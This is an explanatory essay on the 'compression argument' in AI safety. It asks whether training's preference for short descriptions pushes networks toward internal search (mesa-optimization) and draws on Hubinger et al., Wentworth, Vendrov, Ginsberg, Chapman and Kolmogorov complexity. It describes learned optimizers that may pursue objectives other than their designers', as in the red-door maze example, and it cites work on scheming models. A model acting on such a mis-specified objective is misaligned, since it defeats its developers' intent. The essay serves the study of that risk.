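# Does pressure toward short descriptions make trained networks search instead of memorize?

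## The argument and its four premises

The compression argument is a claim in AI safety research about the kind of program that machine learning produces. It holds that a procedure for finding good actions takes less space to write down than a list of good actions for every occasion, so a training process that favors short solutions will tend to produce networks that search for good actions. Researchers care about the claim because a network that searches for good actions needs some standard of "good", and that standard may differ from the one its designers intended.

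### How training selects a policy

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Developers choose a measure of success, run the network on many examples, and let an algorithm such as gradient descent repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the score. The result is a policy, a mapping from what a system observes to what it does. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems on rewards. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines a policy as a function that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state.

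Many different programs can carry out the same policy. The most straightforward is a lookup table, which has one entry for each situation. The textbook chapter *Policy Function Approximations and Policy Search* gives the example of a list that pairs each state of a chess board with a move. A program can also search, which means it generates candidate actions or plans, scores them against an objective, and returns the best. To score them, it needs a world model, meaning knowledge of how actions lead to outcomes. Or the program can use heuristics, rules that map features of a situation directly to an action or an estimate without comparing candidates, such as "if an undefended piece is under attack, move it".

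A system's behavior does not always reveal whether it searches or relies on memorized answers. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), who gave the compression argument its standard form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, therefore define an optimizer by its internal structure. An optimizer searches through a space of possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no such search, and the optimizing was done by the person who designed it.

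On this definition, training always involves at least one optimizer, the training process itself, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base optimizer. If the trained network also runs an optimization process for some objective, it is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" serves as the opposite of "meta"). Nobody specifies a mesa-optimizer's objective, which is whatever criterion happened to produce good scores in training. Several criteria may fit the training record equally well. In a toy example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new place with blue doors and other objects that are red, the agent may head for the doors or for the red objects.

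### The 2019 passage

Hubinger and colleagues give their version of the argument under the heading "Compression of complex policies". They argue that some tasks require a very complex policy, while base optimizers are generally biased toward learned algorithms of lower complexity. All else being equal, the base optimizer is therefore pushed toward a highly compressed policy. One way to compress a policy is to exploit general features of the task, as a mesa-optimizer does, instead of memorizing the correct output for each input. The weights then need to store only a way of searching for the policy, not its details. They can store even less if the network can work out at run time which features of its environment matter.

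The authors call a mesa-optimizer "an example" of a compressed policy, and they do not claim that it is the only one or the shortest. In tic-tac-toe, a small program applying simple rules plays perfectly, so a base optimizer has no need of a mesa-optimizer. A classifier trained on random noise has no general features to exploit, so the authors think it is unlikely to benefit from compression at all. Pressure toward short descriptions should favor search most where the details vary enormously but the high-level structure stays the same, as in chess and Go, though the authors add that strong enough pressure might produce a search even from training on a single maze.

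The same paper contains a neighboring argument that needs no preference for brevity, and it helps to keep the two apart. Suppose an environment has *N* different instances, each of which requires a completely distinct policy. Training has a budget *P* of optimization power, measured in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the space of possible policies. Producing a network that can apply *x* bits of optimization of its own at run time uses up *f(x)* of that budget. The remainder has to spread over all *N* instances, whereas the network can direct its own effort entirely at the instance in front of it. Each instance therefore receives

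(*P* − *f(x)*) / *N* + *x*

bits in total, and the model assumes that training settles on the *x* that makes this sum largest. One more bit of run-time optimization adds a whole bit to every instance and takes only *f′(x)/N* away from it, so the trade pays as long as *f′(x)* is smaller than *N*. With ten instances that is a demanding condition. With a million it hardly constrains anything, short of the budget running out. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications. The one that matters most here is the assumption that every instance needs its own policy, since it excludes by stipulation any rule that serves thousands of instances at once, and such rules are the main rivals of search.

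### Wentworth's stronger version

John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment on the forum LessWrong, relied much more heavily on compression. In an August 2022 exchange there, he called it the main reason to expect search inside trained systems. He also concluded that one can "probably rule out" a system made of many computations that each switch on in particular situations, because it would encode a policy much less compactly than a search with a few simple objectives. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (Vendrov, 2022) quoted that conclusion as the stronger form of the 2019 argument and tried to rebut both.

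Two days later, Wentworth (2022) gave a longer statement in *What's General-Purpose Search* and supplied a mechanism. A policy that needs fewer weights leaves more of them free to take any value, so it fills a larger volume of the space of possible weight settings, and training is more likely to find it. Wentworth adds the condition that the training environment be varied. A system that meets a wide variety of problems in training has to be general, and if it also has to be compact, it will get its generality from a few general parts instead of many specialized ones. On this account, search has a further advantage because it can call itself. Planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle involves planning drives to places in between, such as Sacramento, and a single procedure that accepts any start and destination can plan every leg.

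Vendrov partly conceded in the comments. He agreed that general methods for generating heuristics were a strong reason to expect something like A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, inside trained networks. He also accepted the point about search calling itself, but only for recurrent networks, which pass intermediate results from one step to the next, and not for the transformers then in use. He still maintained that the compression argument was wrong for machine learning as people practiced it. The two writers thus ended up closer on the conclusion than on the argument, since one can expect trained networks to search without believing that compression is the reason.

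### Two meanings of "search"

The disagreement was partly about what "search" means. Vendrov meant a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best one, and he counted a process as more search-like the more candidates it considers. His central examples are gradient descent and A*, and his central counter-example is a thermostat. He took the idea from *Selection vs Control* (2019), where Demski uses "selection" for trying out explicitly given options and keeping a good one, and "control" for steering through events that happen only once. A heat-seeking missile is a typical controller. Even if it keeps a simple model of where its target is, it might choose its course by formula, without comparing alternatives. A chess program does both, since it steers a single game by selecting among the many moves it examines.

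Demski also notes that Hubinger and colleagues limited their definition of an optimizer to selection, and doubts that this was clearly the right choice. The definition leaves out powerful controllers such as plants, which do complicated things in complicated environments without an explicit internal target.

Wentworth's meaning is much wider. For him, a general-purpose search is any process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The definition doesn't specify how the process finds the plan. His example is a person planning a trip to the grocery store. A busy person looks at the calendar first, because time is scarce, finds a gap, and then picks a store close to the day's other errands, rather than listing a thousand possible trips and rating them.

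A commenter on Vendrov's post complained that this definition seemed to cover every way of solving a problem, including lookup tables. The reply was that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. Vendrov's test case was Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear equations. He found it strange to call this a search, because it computes the answer directly and never considers a wrong one. He also judged human problem solvers "not very search-like", since by his estimate they evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities directly and rely on abstraction and analogy for the rest. Wentworth, by contrast, treats them as the model case. A forum post from that November, *Searching for Search*, concedes that people can point to clear examples of search but do not know what the general class is.

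From here on, "search" has a narrow sense, which is generating candidates, scoring them against an objective and returning the best. "General problem solving" refers to the wide sense. The narrow sense matches the 2019 definition and includes an explicit objective, which is what makes a mesa-optimizer worrying. Its drawback is that evidence that networks do not compare candidates would not refute Wentworth's claim, because a network could still be a capable general problem solver that works in some other way.

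### The premises

The 2019 passage moves quickly from "training favors compressed policies" to "training favors mesa-optimizers". Spelled out, the step takes four premises:

1. In a rich environment, a lookup table is too large for a network to store.
2. A search procedure, its objective and its world model are short when taken together.
3. Training favors short policies, and does so strongly enough to matter.
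4. No equally good short policy does without search, and the network can afford the search at run time.

The claim about tables is familiar from introductory AI courses. Pollett's (2022) lecture notes for one such course present an agent that looks up each action in a table indexed by everything it has perceived so far, and describe the challenge of AI as getting rational behavior "from a smallish program rather than a vast table". If the table fits, as it would for a game as small as tic-tac-toe, memorizing takes little space and there is no pressure to find something cleverer. If the table is too big, that rules out only the table, and the policy may still have many short forms, with or without search.

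The second premise concerns which parts of a search policy count toward its length. Hubinger and colleagues stress that a search procedure takes little to encode. But a program that searches for chess moves cannot score any candidate without knowing how the pieces move, so the weights must also encode a world model and an objective, except for whatever the network can pick up at run time. In a messy environment, the world model could be by far the longest part. If the whole policy is as long as its rivals, a preference for short policies gives training no reason to produce search. A rival policy may need much of the same knowledge, however, and then only the difference in length matters.

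*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the online version of the argument by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, gives three sources for the preference for short descriptions. Developers may add an explicit penalty on the weights or build in constraints such as shared weights. Networks tend to fit simple functions to data even without a penalty. A network of limited size also has to get as much performance as it can from its limited capacity. Hubinger and colleagues find it plausible that a process looking for the shortest source code would find an optimizer, but say the matter is less clear for realistic training.

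This premise matters a lot because good behavior alone doesn't determine which kind of network training produces. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, suggested to Hubinger that gradient descent mostly selects on behavior. Hubinger agreed, and replied that a network with an internal objective and a network with a bunch of heuristics can produce the same results throughout training. Which one emerges must then depend on the built-in leanings of the training process. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has since published a model of what training selects that also combines the behavior that gets a pattern selected with implicit priors over patterns. If the leaning toward short descriptions is weak, size won't predict what training finds, even when tables are huge and searches are tiny. A strong leaning is not sufficient either, because gradient descent proceeds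 by small improvements, and Hubinger and colleagues warn that a large part of a search algorithm might have to be in place before performance improves at all.

The last premise contains two claims that can fail separately. Tic-tac-toe is a case where the first is false, since short rules play perfectly without comparing anything. If richer tasks also have short rules, pressure toward brevity may lead to those rules instead of search. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger guessed that OpenAI Five, a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level, consisted mostly of heuristics with little search, and that most systems of the time had almost no internal search. He could only guess because nobody could look inside the networks and check. Still, Hubinger, one of the argument's authors, found strong play without much search believable, at least for a system whose heuristics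 could take up a lot of space.

The argument assumes that a network has enough computation to search. This premise fails if a search needs more steps than the network can run for each output, or uses computation that a better policy could have used. The search then earns a worse score, and training won't select it, however short its description. Hubinger and colleagues themselves expect a penalty on running time to work against mesa-optimizers. Vendrov's rebuttal rests mainly on the limits on computation, but he makes an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes. With no shortcut available, a network loses little or nothing by searching, and he thinks a preference for simplicity could then decide the outcome.

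## How large a table for every situation would be

The first premise of the compression argument is that a network has no room for a lookup table. A table's size is the number of situations it covers times the length of one entry. Board games are convenient first examples because their rules determine which situations can arise.

### Positions, prompts and conversations

In *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, the computer scientist John Tromp estimated that number by sampling. He and his collaborators drew two million random arrangements of pieces from a larger set of candidates, and for each one they either found a game that reaches it or proved that no game does. An earlier batch of one million, which he reported in the forum thread *On the number of chess positions*, contained 56,011 legal positions and gave an estimate of (4.79 ± 0.04) × 10^44.

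Even at one bit per position, a table for all of chess would take 4.8 × 10^44 bits, about 3 × 10^31 times the 1.6 × 10^13 bits in a network with a trillion 16-bit weights. Many of the positions are bizarre, because a pawn that crosses the board can become a queen or another piece, and a legal game can fill up with extra queens. The mathematician Daniel Gourion proved that fewer than 4 × 10^37 arrangements are possible if no pawn has ever promoted. That is an upper bound, but even a table covering a billionth as many positions would take more than 10^15 times the space in the network.

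A table for Go would be far larger. Each of the board's 361 points is empty, black or white, which allows 3^361 arrangements, or about 1.7 × 10^172. Tromp finished an exact count in 2016 and found that a little over one percent of them, about 2.1 × 10^170, are legal.

Chess programs use lookup tables when only a few pieces are left, because there are few enough positions to store the result of perfect play for each one. The best-known set of these endgame tables, Syzygy, covers positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, and stores more than 400 trillion of them in less than 20 terabytes. The six-piece tables take about 150 gigabytes, so adding one piece made the collection over a hundred times larger, and a game starts with 32. The seven-piece tables use less than half a bit per position, which is possible only because the results follow patterns that a compression program can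 exploit.

A table for language becomes too large much sooner. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are 50,000^20, or about 10^94, different prompts of 20 tokens, the length of a short sentence. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, but the table would be too large even without them. If only ten of the 50,000 tokens made sense at each step, there would still be 10^20 sensible prompts of 20 tokens, millions of times more than the number of bits in the trillion-weight network, and 10^200 sensible prompts of 200 tokens.

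The philosopher Ned Block built a thought experiment on such a table in 1981. He imagined a judge who types messages to an unseen partner for a fixed time, say an hour. Only finitely many exchanges fit into an hour, so programmers with unlimited time could list them all and keep those in which the partner's side makes sense. After each of the judge's messages, a machine storing this list finds an exchange that begins with everything typed so far and types the reply that comes next in it. The machine would converse as well as a sensible person. Block nevertheless argued that it has the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking when they drew up the list.

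Block needed the machine only to be possible in principle. The compression argument depends on the list being too large for anyone ever to store. A network that holds good hour-long conversations on topics the judge chooses must therefore produce most of its replies without looking them up.

### Situations that never come up

All these figures assume an entry for every possible situation, but a system can perform well with fewer. If the environment always starts in the same state and is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same result, the system passes through a single sequence of situations. A table that lists the right action at each step of that sequence scores as well as a complete table. For example, a table needs only 40 entries to win a 40-move chess game against a program that always gives the same reply to the same position.

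The saving shrinks quickly once something varies. If the opponent chooses between two replies at every turn, the number of possible games doubles with each move, and a table for 40 moves may need up to 2^40 entries, about a trillion. With ten replies per turn, the limit is 10^40. Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, so the real numbers are lower but still grow too fast for any table.

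Variety between tasks enlarges the table less than variety within a task. A system that faces a hundred fixed mazes can identify the maze and follow a stored route, so its table grows with the number of mazes, not with the number of places it could stand. This works as long as the list of tasks is short. If the task is to find the lowest point of whatever curve the system receives, every new curve needs its own route.

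For a trained network, the first premise depends on how many different situations training presents. Ten trillion training tokens contain at most ten trillion prompts, not 10^94. Storing the next token for each prompt at 16 bits, ignoring the space needed to recognize the prompt, takes 1.6 × 10^14 bits, ten times what a trillion-weight network holds. That margin is far narrower than the one for chess. The premise is safest where training keeps generating new situations, as when a program plays millions of games against changing opponents, because answers stored from past games then help little in the next one.

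### Ginsberg's counting argument

A clever encoding might make a table much smaller than a list of its entries. Matthew Ginsberg addressed this possibility in *Universal Planning* in 1989, during a dispute among AI researchers about whether an agent should plan while it acts. Marcel Schoppers had proposed "universal plans", which fix in advance what an agent will do in every situation, so that it can react at once. Ginsberg defined a universal plan as an arbitrary function from situations to actions that the agent can carry out immediately, which rules out entries such as "think about what to do next". A universal plan is thus a policy, and Ginsberg asked how much space it takes to write one down.

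Suppose that the agent has *n* sensors, each reading yes or no, and *a* possible actions, each of which it either takes or doesn't. Ginsberg assumes that the sensors are independent, so every combination of readings can occur, and that the readings are enough to determine the right action. There are then 2^*n* situations. In each of them the agent can take any of 2^*a* combinations of actions, so the number of different policies is

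(2^*a*)^(2^*n*).

Next, count the circuits that could carry out these policies. A circuit consists of gates, each of which takes two yes/no inputs and produces one yes/no output. Two inputs have four possible combinations, and a gate may answer yes or no to each, so there are 2^4 = 16 kinds of gate. Choosing a kind for each of *g* gates gives 16^*g* possibilities. The circuit also needs wiring. Each gate has two inputs and each action has one wire that triggers it, which makes 2*g* + *a* connections, and each connection can start at any of the *g* gates or *n* sensors. The number of circuits with *g* gates is therefore at most

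16^*g* × (*g* + *n*)^(2*g* + *a*).

Each circuit carries out only one policy. If there are fewer circuits than policies, some policies have no circuit of that size. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the comparison into one between

4*g* + (2*g* + *a*) log₂(*g* + *n*) and *a* × 2^*n*.

The first quantity grows only slightly faster than the number of gates, while the second doubles with every additional sensor. In the simplest case, the agent has one action and decides only whether to take it. If *g* + *n* is at most 2^*n*, its base-2 logarithm is at most *n*, so the circuits can cover every policy only if *g* is at least (2^*n* − *n*) / (2*n* + 4), or roughly 2^*n* / (2*n*).

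Ginsberg summarized the result as a number of gates "on the order of" 2^*n*. Claude Shannon had shown in 1949 that most functions of *n* yes/no inputs need about 2^*n* / *n* switching elements. Ginsberg's formula counts each circuit many times, because renumbering the gates leaves a circuit unchanged. Correcting for this gives Shannon's figure. The difference between the estimates hardly matters, because for large *n* even the smaller one nearly doubles with each added input.

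The argument concerns typical policies. With 20 sensors and one action, there are 2^1,048,576 policies but only around 2^652,000 circuits with up to 20,000 gates, so fewer than one policy in 2^390,000 has a circuit that small. The circuit count includes every possible way of wiring the gates, so a clever encoding cannot get around this limit.

Accepting an approximate policy doesn't help much either. Ginsberg considered an agent whose movements may be slightly off, for instance 1.5 inches instead of 1.6, and argued that even if all actions are lumped together, so that the circuit decides only whether to act, it still needs an exponential number of gates. Letting the agent choose wrongly in one situation out of a hundred also helps little, because it reduces the information a typical policy requires by only about 8 percent.

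### Structure and the fruitcake problem

Two replies to Ginsberg appeared in the same issue of *AI Magazine*. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, David Chapman (1989) accepted the arithmetic but denied that it applied to real tasks. He pointed out that the proof concerns arbitrary functions, and that it would also show that vision requires circuits whose size is exponential in the number of pixels, or that business data processing takes work exponential in the number of records. Neither is true, because these tasks have a lot of structure. The rules of a domain exclude many inputs, and a system can sort the rest, with little computation, into classes of inputs that need the same treatment.

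Ginsberg anticipated this objection. He conceded that a policy could be short if the sensors already delivered something close to the answer or, in the extreme case, simply read "take action 1 now". But he said Schoppers had to show that real tasks were like this, and he doubted that they were. In chess, moving one piece by a single square can change the best move. He thought everyday tasks were similar. Someone trying to stack two blocks while a baby keeps moving the first one might carry both at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the choice may depend on where the baby is and even on whose baby it is.

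The test case was a puzzle in which an agent has to stack nine toy blocks that carry the letters of "fruitcake" so that they spell the word. Ginsberg noted that there are more than 9! (362,880) situations and called it impractical to specify an action for each if the sensors reported only whether a given block had anything on top of it. Nine blocks can form about 4.6 million arrangements of stacks, and a table of that size would fit on any phone today, but the number of arrangements grows very quickly as blocks are added. Chapman therefore gave his program, Blockhead, a version with 45 blocks and 45! (about 10^56) configurations, and the more general job of copying any stack put in front of it.

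Blockhead consists of a visual system and a central circuit of 152 gates. The circuit gets information about the scene only through a handful of markers that point to places in the picture. It can move a marker a set distance in some direction, make it jump to the next object, or place it on top of another marker or on a block with a given letter. The visual system reports whether a marker points at a block, the table or empty space, which letter a marked block carries, and whether two markers coincide.

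To copy a stack, the circuit first places a marker on any block, moves it down to the table, then moves it up one step to the bottom block. It then jumps the marker to the right until there are no more stacks, which leaves it at the bottom of the rightmost stack, the one to copy. Next it places a second marker on a block elsewhere with the same letter as the marked one, and moves a third marker from there to the top of that block's pile. If the second and third markers are on different blocks, other blocks are on top of the one it needs. The circuit moves the top block to the table and checks again until the needed block is free. It puts that block in place, moves the first marker up one block in the original stack, and repeats the process for the next letter. When the first marker reaches empty space, the copy is complete.

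The routine doesn't refer to the total number of blocks, and it ignores almost everything about the scene. It digs out a block the same way no matter which other blocks lie on top, so it treats all configurations that differ only in that respect alike. Chapman reported that Blockhead acts correctly in all 10^56 configurations. It doesn't compare plans and, by his account, doesn't use a world model.

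The figure of 152 gates somewhat understates the program's size because it leaves out the visual system. Chapman did not build that system realistically. His version read the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation's data instead of from an image. Ginsberg had already complained that Nils Nilsson, another researcher in the debate, solved the fruitcake problem only by inventing sensors for it, including one that reported how much of the word was already in place. Chapman's markers are less open to that complaint, since he designed them for general use and argued from psychological experiments that human vision has similar abilities. He admitted one exception, the ability to recognize letters. Chapman's result suggests that a large but general visual system can make the task-specific part very small.

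Block stacking is also unusually easy. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, describe a method that solves every solvable problem of this kind by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up. It moves each block at most twice. But finding the shortest sequence of moves is NP-hard, so no known method avoids explosive growth in running time on the worst cases, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Whether a task has a short and quick policy can therefore depend on how good the solution must be. If Ginsberg had asked for the fewest possible moves, Blockhead's routine would not have been adequate.

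### What counting leaves open

Schoppers (1989) replied in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* by appealing to the trade-off between storage and thinking time. He wrote that a universal plan stores reactions for whole classes of situations, which takes space but saves time when the agent has to act. He found both extremes undesirable and argued for using more space. Ginsberg's rejoinder, *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, also distinguished plans that specify an action for every situation from those that cover only some and mainly store the results of earlier planning. He had said from the start that he did not object to preparing for all the reasonably likely contingencies. He objected to a complete policy with no ability to work anything out on the spot.

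Five years later, in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Schoppers (1994) objected that Ginsberg's estimate treats the sensors as independent, when in most worlds many combinations of readings never occur. He counted world states, *w*, instead of combinations of readings. The average plan size then grows in proportion to *w* / log *w*. If every combination is possible, *w* is 2^*n* and this becomes Shannon's 2^*n* / *n*, so the correction by itself reduces the estimate only to the extent that the world rules out combinations.

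Schoppers attributed the large saving to another feature of the plans, variables that the agent fills in as it acts. A world of *N* blocks has roughly *N*^*N* states, but the plans for it grew only in proportion to *N*^3. For 45 blocks, that means about 10^74 states but a plan size on the order of 91,000, give or take a constant factor. A rule such as "if something is on top of the block you need, move it to the table" works for any block and any obstacle, so it replaces an enormous number of table entries. Blockhead's markers have much the same effect.

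Chapman's second reply was that Blockhead and its predecessor have memory. Their markers stay where the circuit last put them, so the program can respond differently to identical sensor readings, whereas Ginsberg's policies depend only on the current readings. Memory lets a small circuit work in many steps, and Chapman cited John Tsotsos's result that a little memory can reduce the circuitry for certain visual tasks from exponential to linear in the number of pixels. But the counting argument holds in general. A program with memory and loops is still a string of bits, and there are fewer than 2^*L* programs shorter than *L* bits. Most policies for *n* sensors therefore have no description much shorter than their full table, whatever kind of machine reads it. Only Chapman's first reply, about structure, explains how a short policy is possible at all.

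Peter Jonsson and Christer Bäckström reviewed the exchange in 1996 and found that both sides had argued ingeniously but had not settled the question formally. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, they went on to prove limits on plans that must be both small and fast. The counting argument alone sets no such limits for any particular task, because it does not identify which functions need large representations.

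The count does establish that no network or other device can store unrelated answers to a vast number of situations. If a network of ordinary size does a task well across that many situations, the task must be regular enough to have a short description. The count does not favor search over other short descriptions, because it limits search programs too, which Ginsberg noticed and worried about. A planner that works out each move from the rules exploits regularity, but so do Schoppers's rules with variables and a fixed routine like Blockhead's. Deciding which of them a preference for short policies would pick requires a more precise measure of length.

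## What it means for a policy to be simple

To test the second premise, that a search is short even with its objective and world model included, we need a measure of length that applies equally to tables, rules and search programs. Computer scientists use Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on some fixed general-purpose computer. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) gives the example of "01" repeated 32 times. The string has 64 characters, but a tiny program with a loop can print it. A string of 64 coin flips usually has no description shorter than the flips themselves.

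A policy is a function, so its complexity *K* is the length of the shortest program that returns its action for any situation. *K* does not depend on how long the program runs. No program can compute *K* for every object. Any program that implements the policy gives an upper bound on *K*, and a shorter one gives a tighter bound, but there is no general method for showing that nothing shorter exists. A worked example can therefore show that a search is shorter than some other way of writing a policy, but rarely that it is the shortest.

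*K* also depends on the programming language. Hutter states the standard result that changing the language changes *K* by at most a constant, which is the same for all objects. The constant is the length of an interpreter, a program written in one language that runs code written in the other.

An interpreter's length is negligible next to a chess table of 10^44 bits, but it may matter a lot next to a search program of a few thousand bits. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that one could design a language in which a favored description is the single character "0" and all its competitors are extremely long. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his report *Scheming AIs*, is unsure when it is safe to ignore the interpreter's length.

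A neural network's architecture acts as its programming language, since the weights are in effect instructions that the network's fixed arithmetic carries out. A loop takes one line in Python, but a network that passes its input through each layer once needs separate layers for each iteration. A search could therefore be shorter than a set of rules when both are written in Python, but longer when both are encoded in weights.

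### Adding up the parts of a search

Think of a search procedure as a function that takes an objective and a world model and returns a policy. A general rule in Hutter's guide is that applying a function to an object cannot produce something more complex than the two together, give or take a constant. It follows that

*K*(policy) ≤ *K*(search) + *K*(objective) + *K*(world model) + constant.

The bound holds because the shortest programs for the three parts can be joined into one, with a few added instructions that run the search on the other two parts. This combined program computes the policy, so the shortest program for the policy cannot be longer. The constant covers the added instructions.

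A programmer can write down the rules of chess, the value of a win, a draw and a loss, and a procedure that looks ahead to the end of every possible game in a few thousand characters. Perfect play therefore has a complexity of at most some tens of thousands of bits, although a table of it would have more entries than any device could hold. The table also has low complexity despite its length, because a short program could go through all the positions and print the best move for each. Ginsberg showed by counting that nearly all policies have no short description, so policies that a short search produces are rare exceptions.

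The complexity *K* of a policy does not depend on how a machine carries it out. A machine that stores a complete chess table and a machine that looks ahead to the end of the game make the same moves, so the policy has the same *K* in both, and a preference for policies with low *K* would not favor either machine. The compression argument therefore has to be about the length of the description that the network actually uses, and it has to compare two ways of writing down the same policy.

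The inequality also gives only an upper limit on *K*. If a set of rules produces the same moves in fewer bits than the search, then *K* is at most the length of the rules. Any policy produced by a short search is simple, but the shortest program for a simple policy need not be a search.

### The maze in numbers

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the saving with a single maze. A network receives the maze as input and has to output a path from start to finish. If the maze is long and complicated, a list of every turn is long, but a general procedure for finding paths is fairly short.

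They don't put numbers on the comparison between a memorized list of moves and a search program, but here is an example. Suppose the path through a maze has 100,000 steps, with a choice at each step between left, right and straight on. Choosing among three equally likely options takes log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, so the list takes about 158,500 bits. A breadth-first search, which explores outward from the start one step at a time until it reaches the exit, fits into roughly 500 characters of ordinary code, or 4,000 bits at eight bits per character. That includes the objective (reaching the exit) and a tiny world model (nobody can step through a wall). The list is about 40 times as long as the search program. The two are equally long when the path has about 2,500 steps (4,000 / 1.585), and for shorter paths the list is shorter.

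The break-even point depends heavily on how many steps involve a real choice and how many mazes the network is trained on. Many steps in a maze just follow a corridor, so a list can leave them out if the program has a rule for following corridors. If only one step in ten is a real choice, the list shrinks to about 15,850 bits and the break-even path grows to about 25,000 steps. Training on several mazes shortens the break-even path, because each maze needs its own list while the search stays the same length. With 100 steps per maze and a three-way choice at each, the lists together become as long as the search after about 25 mazes.

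The two programs make identical moves in the single training maze. In a second maze, the list sends the agent into walls, while the search finds the exit. The way a network encodes its policy can therefore affect how it behaves in new mazes, even if it makes no difference to the training score.

### What the maze leaves out

The search program is so short because the maze arrives as input. In the notation of Hutter's guide, *K*(*x* | *y*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* when it receives *y*, and in the example *K*(path | maze) is at most about 4,000 bits. Now suppose the agent has to cross the same maze without seeing a map, so its weights must hold the map as well as the search program. A shortest path of 100,000 steps never visits a place twice, so the maze has more than 100,000 cells. Recording whether each cell has a wall on its right and a wall below takes two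 bits per cell, or over 200,000 bits. With the search program added, the total exceeds 204,000 bits, and the list of turns is now shorter because it leaves out the dead ends and everything else off the path.

Most environments fall between these extremes. An agent observes part of its situation and has to fill in the rest from what its weights store. Working out the important features at run time, as Hubinger and colleagues suggest, reduces what the weights must hold. But the network still needs enough stored knowledge to do so, and the argument doesn't establish a limit on how much.

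Games with short rules raise a similar problem. A program that looks ahead to the end of every possible chess game is short but could never finish, so a practical program also needs heuristics to pick promising moves and judge unfinished positions. Hubinger and colleagues call the strategy that works for chess, shogi and Go "heuristic-guided tree search". The tree search takes a few pages of code, but the heuristics in modern programs of this kind are neural networks with millions of weights. Nearly all of the program's length is in the heuristics, and a policy that didn't search would need something like them too.

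Suppose a delivery robot works in an open environment, and its knowledge of streets, vehicles and people takes a gigabyte, or eight billion bits, while its search procedure and objective take 10,000 bits. The search and objective make up about one part in 800,000 of the whole. A rival policy that uses the same knowledge but replaces the search with 50,000 bits of rules is 40,000 bits longer, a difference of 0.0005 percent. If each extra bit halved the chance that training finds a policy, training would almost certainly find the shorter policy rather than the longer one, no matter how much knowledge the two share. If the pressure toward brevity is much weaker, other influences on training could easily outweigh a difference of this size.

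The two policies may also need different amounts of knowledge. A search has to predict the outcome of each plan it compares, including the ones it rejects. A robot that crosses the road by searching has to predict how the cars will move if it sets off now, waits or turns back. A robot with the rule "cross when no car is within 100 meters" only has to recognize cars and judge distances. When the rule works well enough, the search policy is longer because it needs a world model to make its predictions, even if the search procedure itself is very short.

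The objective may need a shorter description than the inequality suggests, because it can refer to things that the world model already describes. Carlsmith roughly calculates that if a model has 2^50 concepts, any of which could be its goal, a 50-bit label is enough to pick one out. If each bit takes one weight, the label uses one twenty-billionth of a network with a trillion weights. Carlsmith was comparing models with different goals, and he concluded that their goals probably differ very little in length. For the compression argument, the calculation suggests that a network with a rich world model could add an objective with very little extra description. Carlsmith is less sure that the complexity of each part can be counted separately. Hubinger's analysis, which Carlsmith reports, adds up the complexity of the world model, the optimization procedure and the goal. Carlsmith objects that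 some goals may require additional reasoning, which would make the procedure longer.

The second premise is thus plausible for the search procedure and the objective but doubtful for the world model. In an open environment, search has a shorter description than the alternatives only if they must encode nearly as much information about the world.

### Three things called simplicity

So far, "short" has referred to the length of a program in an ordinary programming language. Carlsmith calls this "re-writing simplicity", which is measured by rewriting a network's algorithm in a language such as Python and taking the length of the code. Unlike *K*, this measure depends on the algorithm as well as the behavior. If a network has memorized a chess table, its algorithm takes a long program to write out, even though a short program could compute the same policy.

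He often prefers to measure simplicity by counting the weights a network uses to encode the algorithm, which he calls "parameter simplicity". This measure doesn't require an arbitrary choice of programming language, and it relates to something training has to use sparingly, because weights not needed for one task can serve another. The number of bits needed to encode the weights is a closely related measure.

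Under special conditions, program length and the size of the weights are closely linked. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies a transformer that applies the same block of layers over and over and has unlimited memory. Each weight can take only a fixed set of values, the smallest of which, apart from zero, has size *δ*. Musat adds up the sizes of all the weights, each raised to some power *p*, and divides the sum by *δ*^*p*. The resulting number is at least as large as the number of nonzero weights. He proves that for a function *f*, the smallest value that any such network can achieve approaches

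*K*(*f*) / log₂ *K*(*f*)

as *K*(*f*) grows.

The logarithm appears because most of the information in a nonzero weight is its position. Its value takes only a few bits to state, but its position among *n* possible ones takes about log₂ *n* bits. One half of the proof turns a network into a program by listing the nonzero weights with their positions and adding a fixed simulator that runs the network. The other half builds a network whose pattern of nonzero weights encodes a given program. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights.

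Musat's theorem concerns the smallest network that computes a function, which training may never find. The theorem also requires a network that can loop. In a network with a fixed number of layers, a short program that loops many times may need a great many weights, so program length and network size can differ widely.

A third use of "simple" refers to the share of all possible weight settings that produce a given behavior. Wentworth's step from fewer weights to a larger volume depends on this meaning. The step is reasonable if each behavior has one typical encoding, but a behavior may have many. Suppose behavior A can be produced in only one way, which fixes 30 bits of the weights, while behavior B can be produced in 2^15 non-overlapping ways, each fixing 40 bits. A then occupies a share of 2^−30, and B occupies 2^15 × 2^−40 = 2^−25, which is 32 times as much, although B's shortest encoding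 is 10 bits longer.

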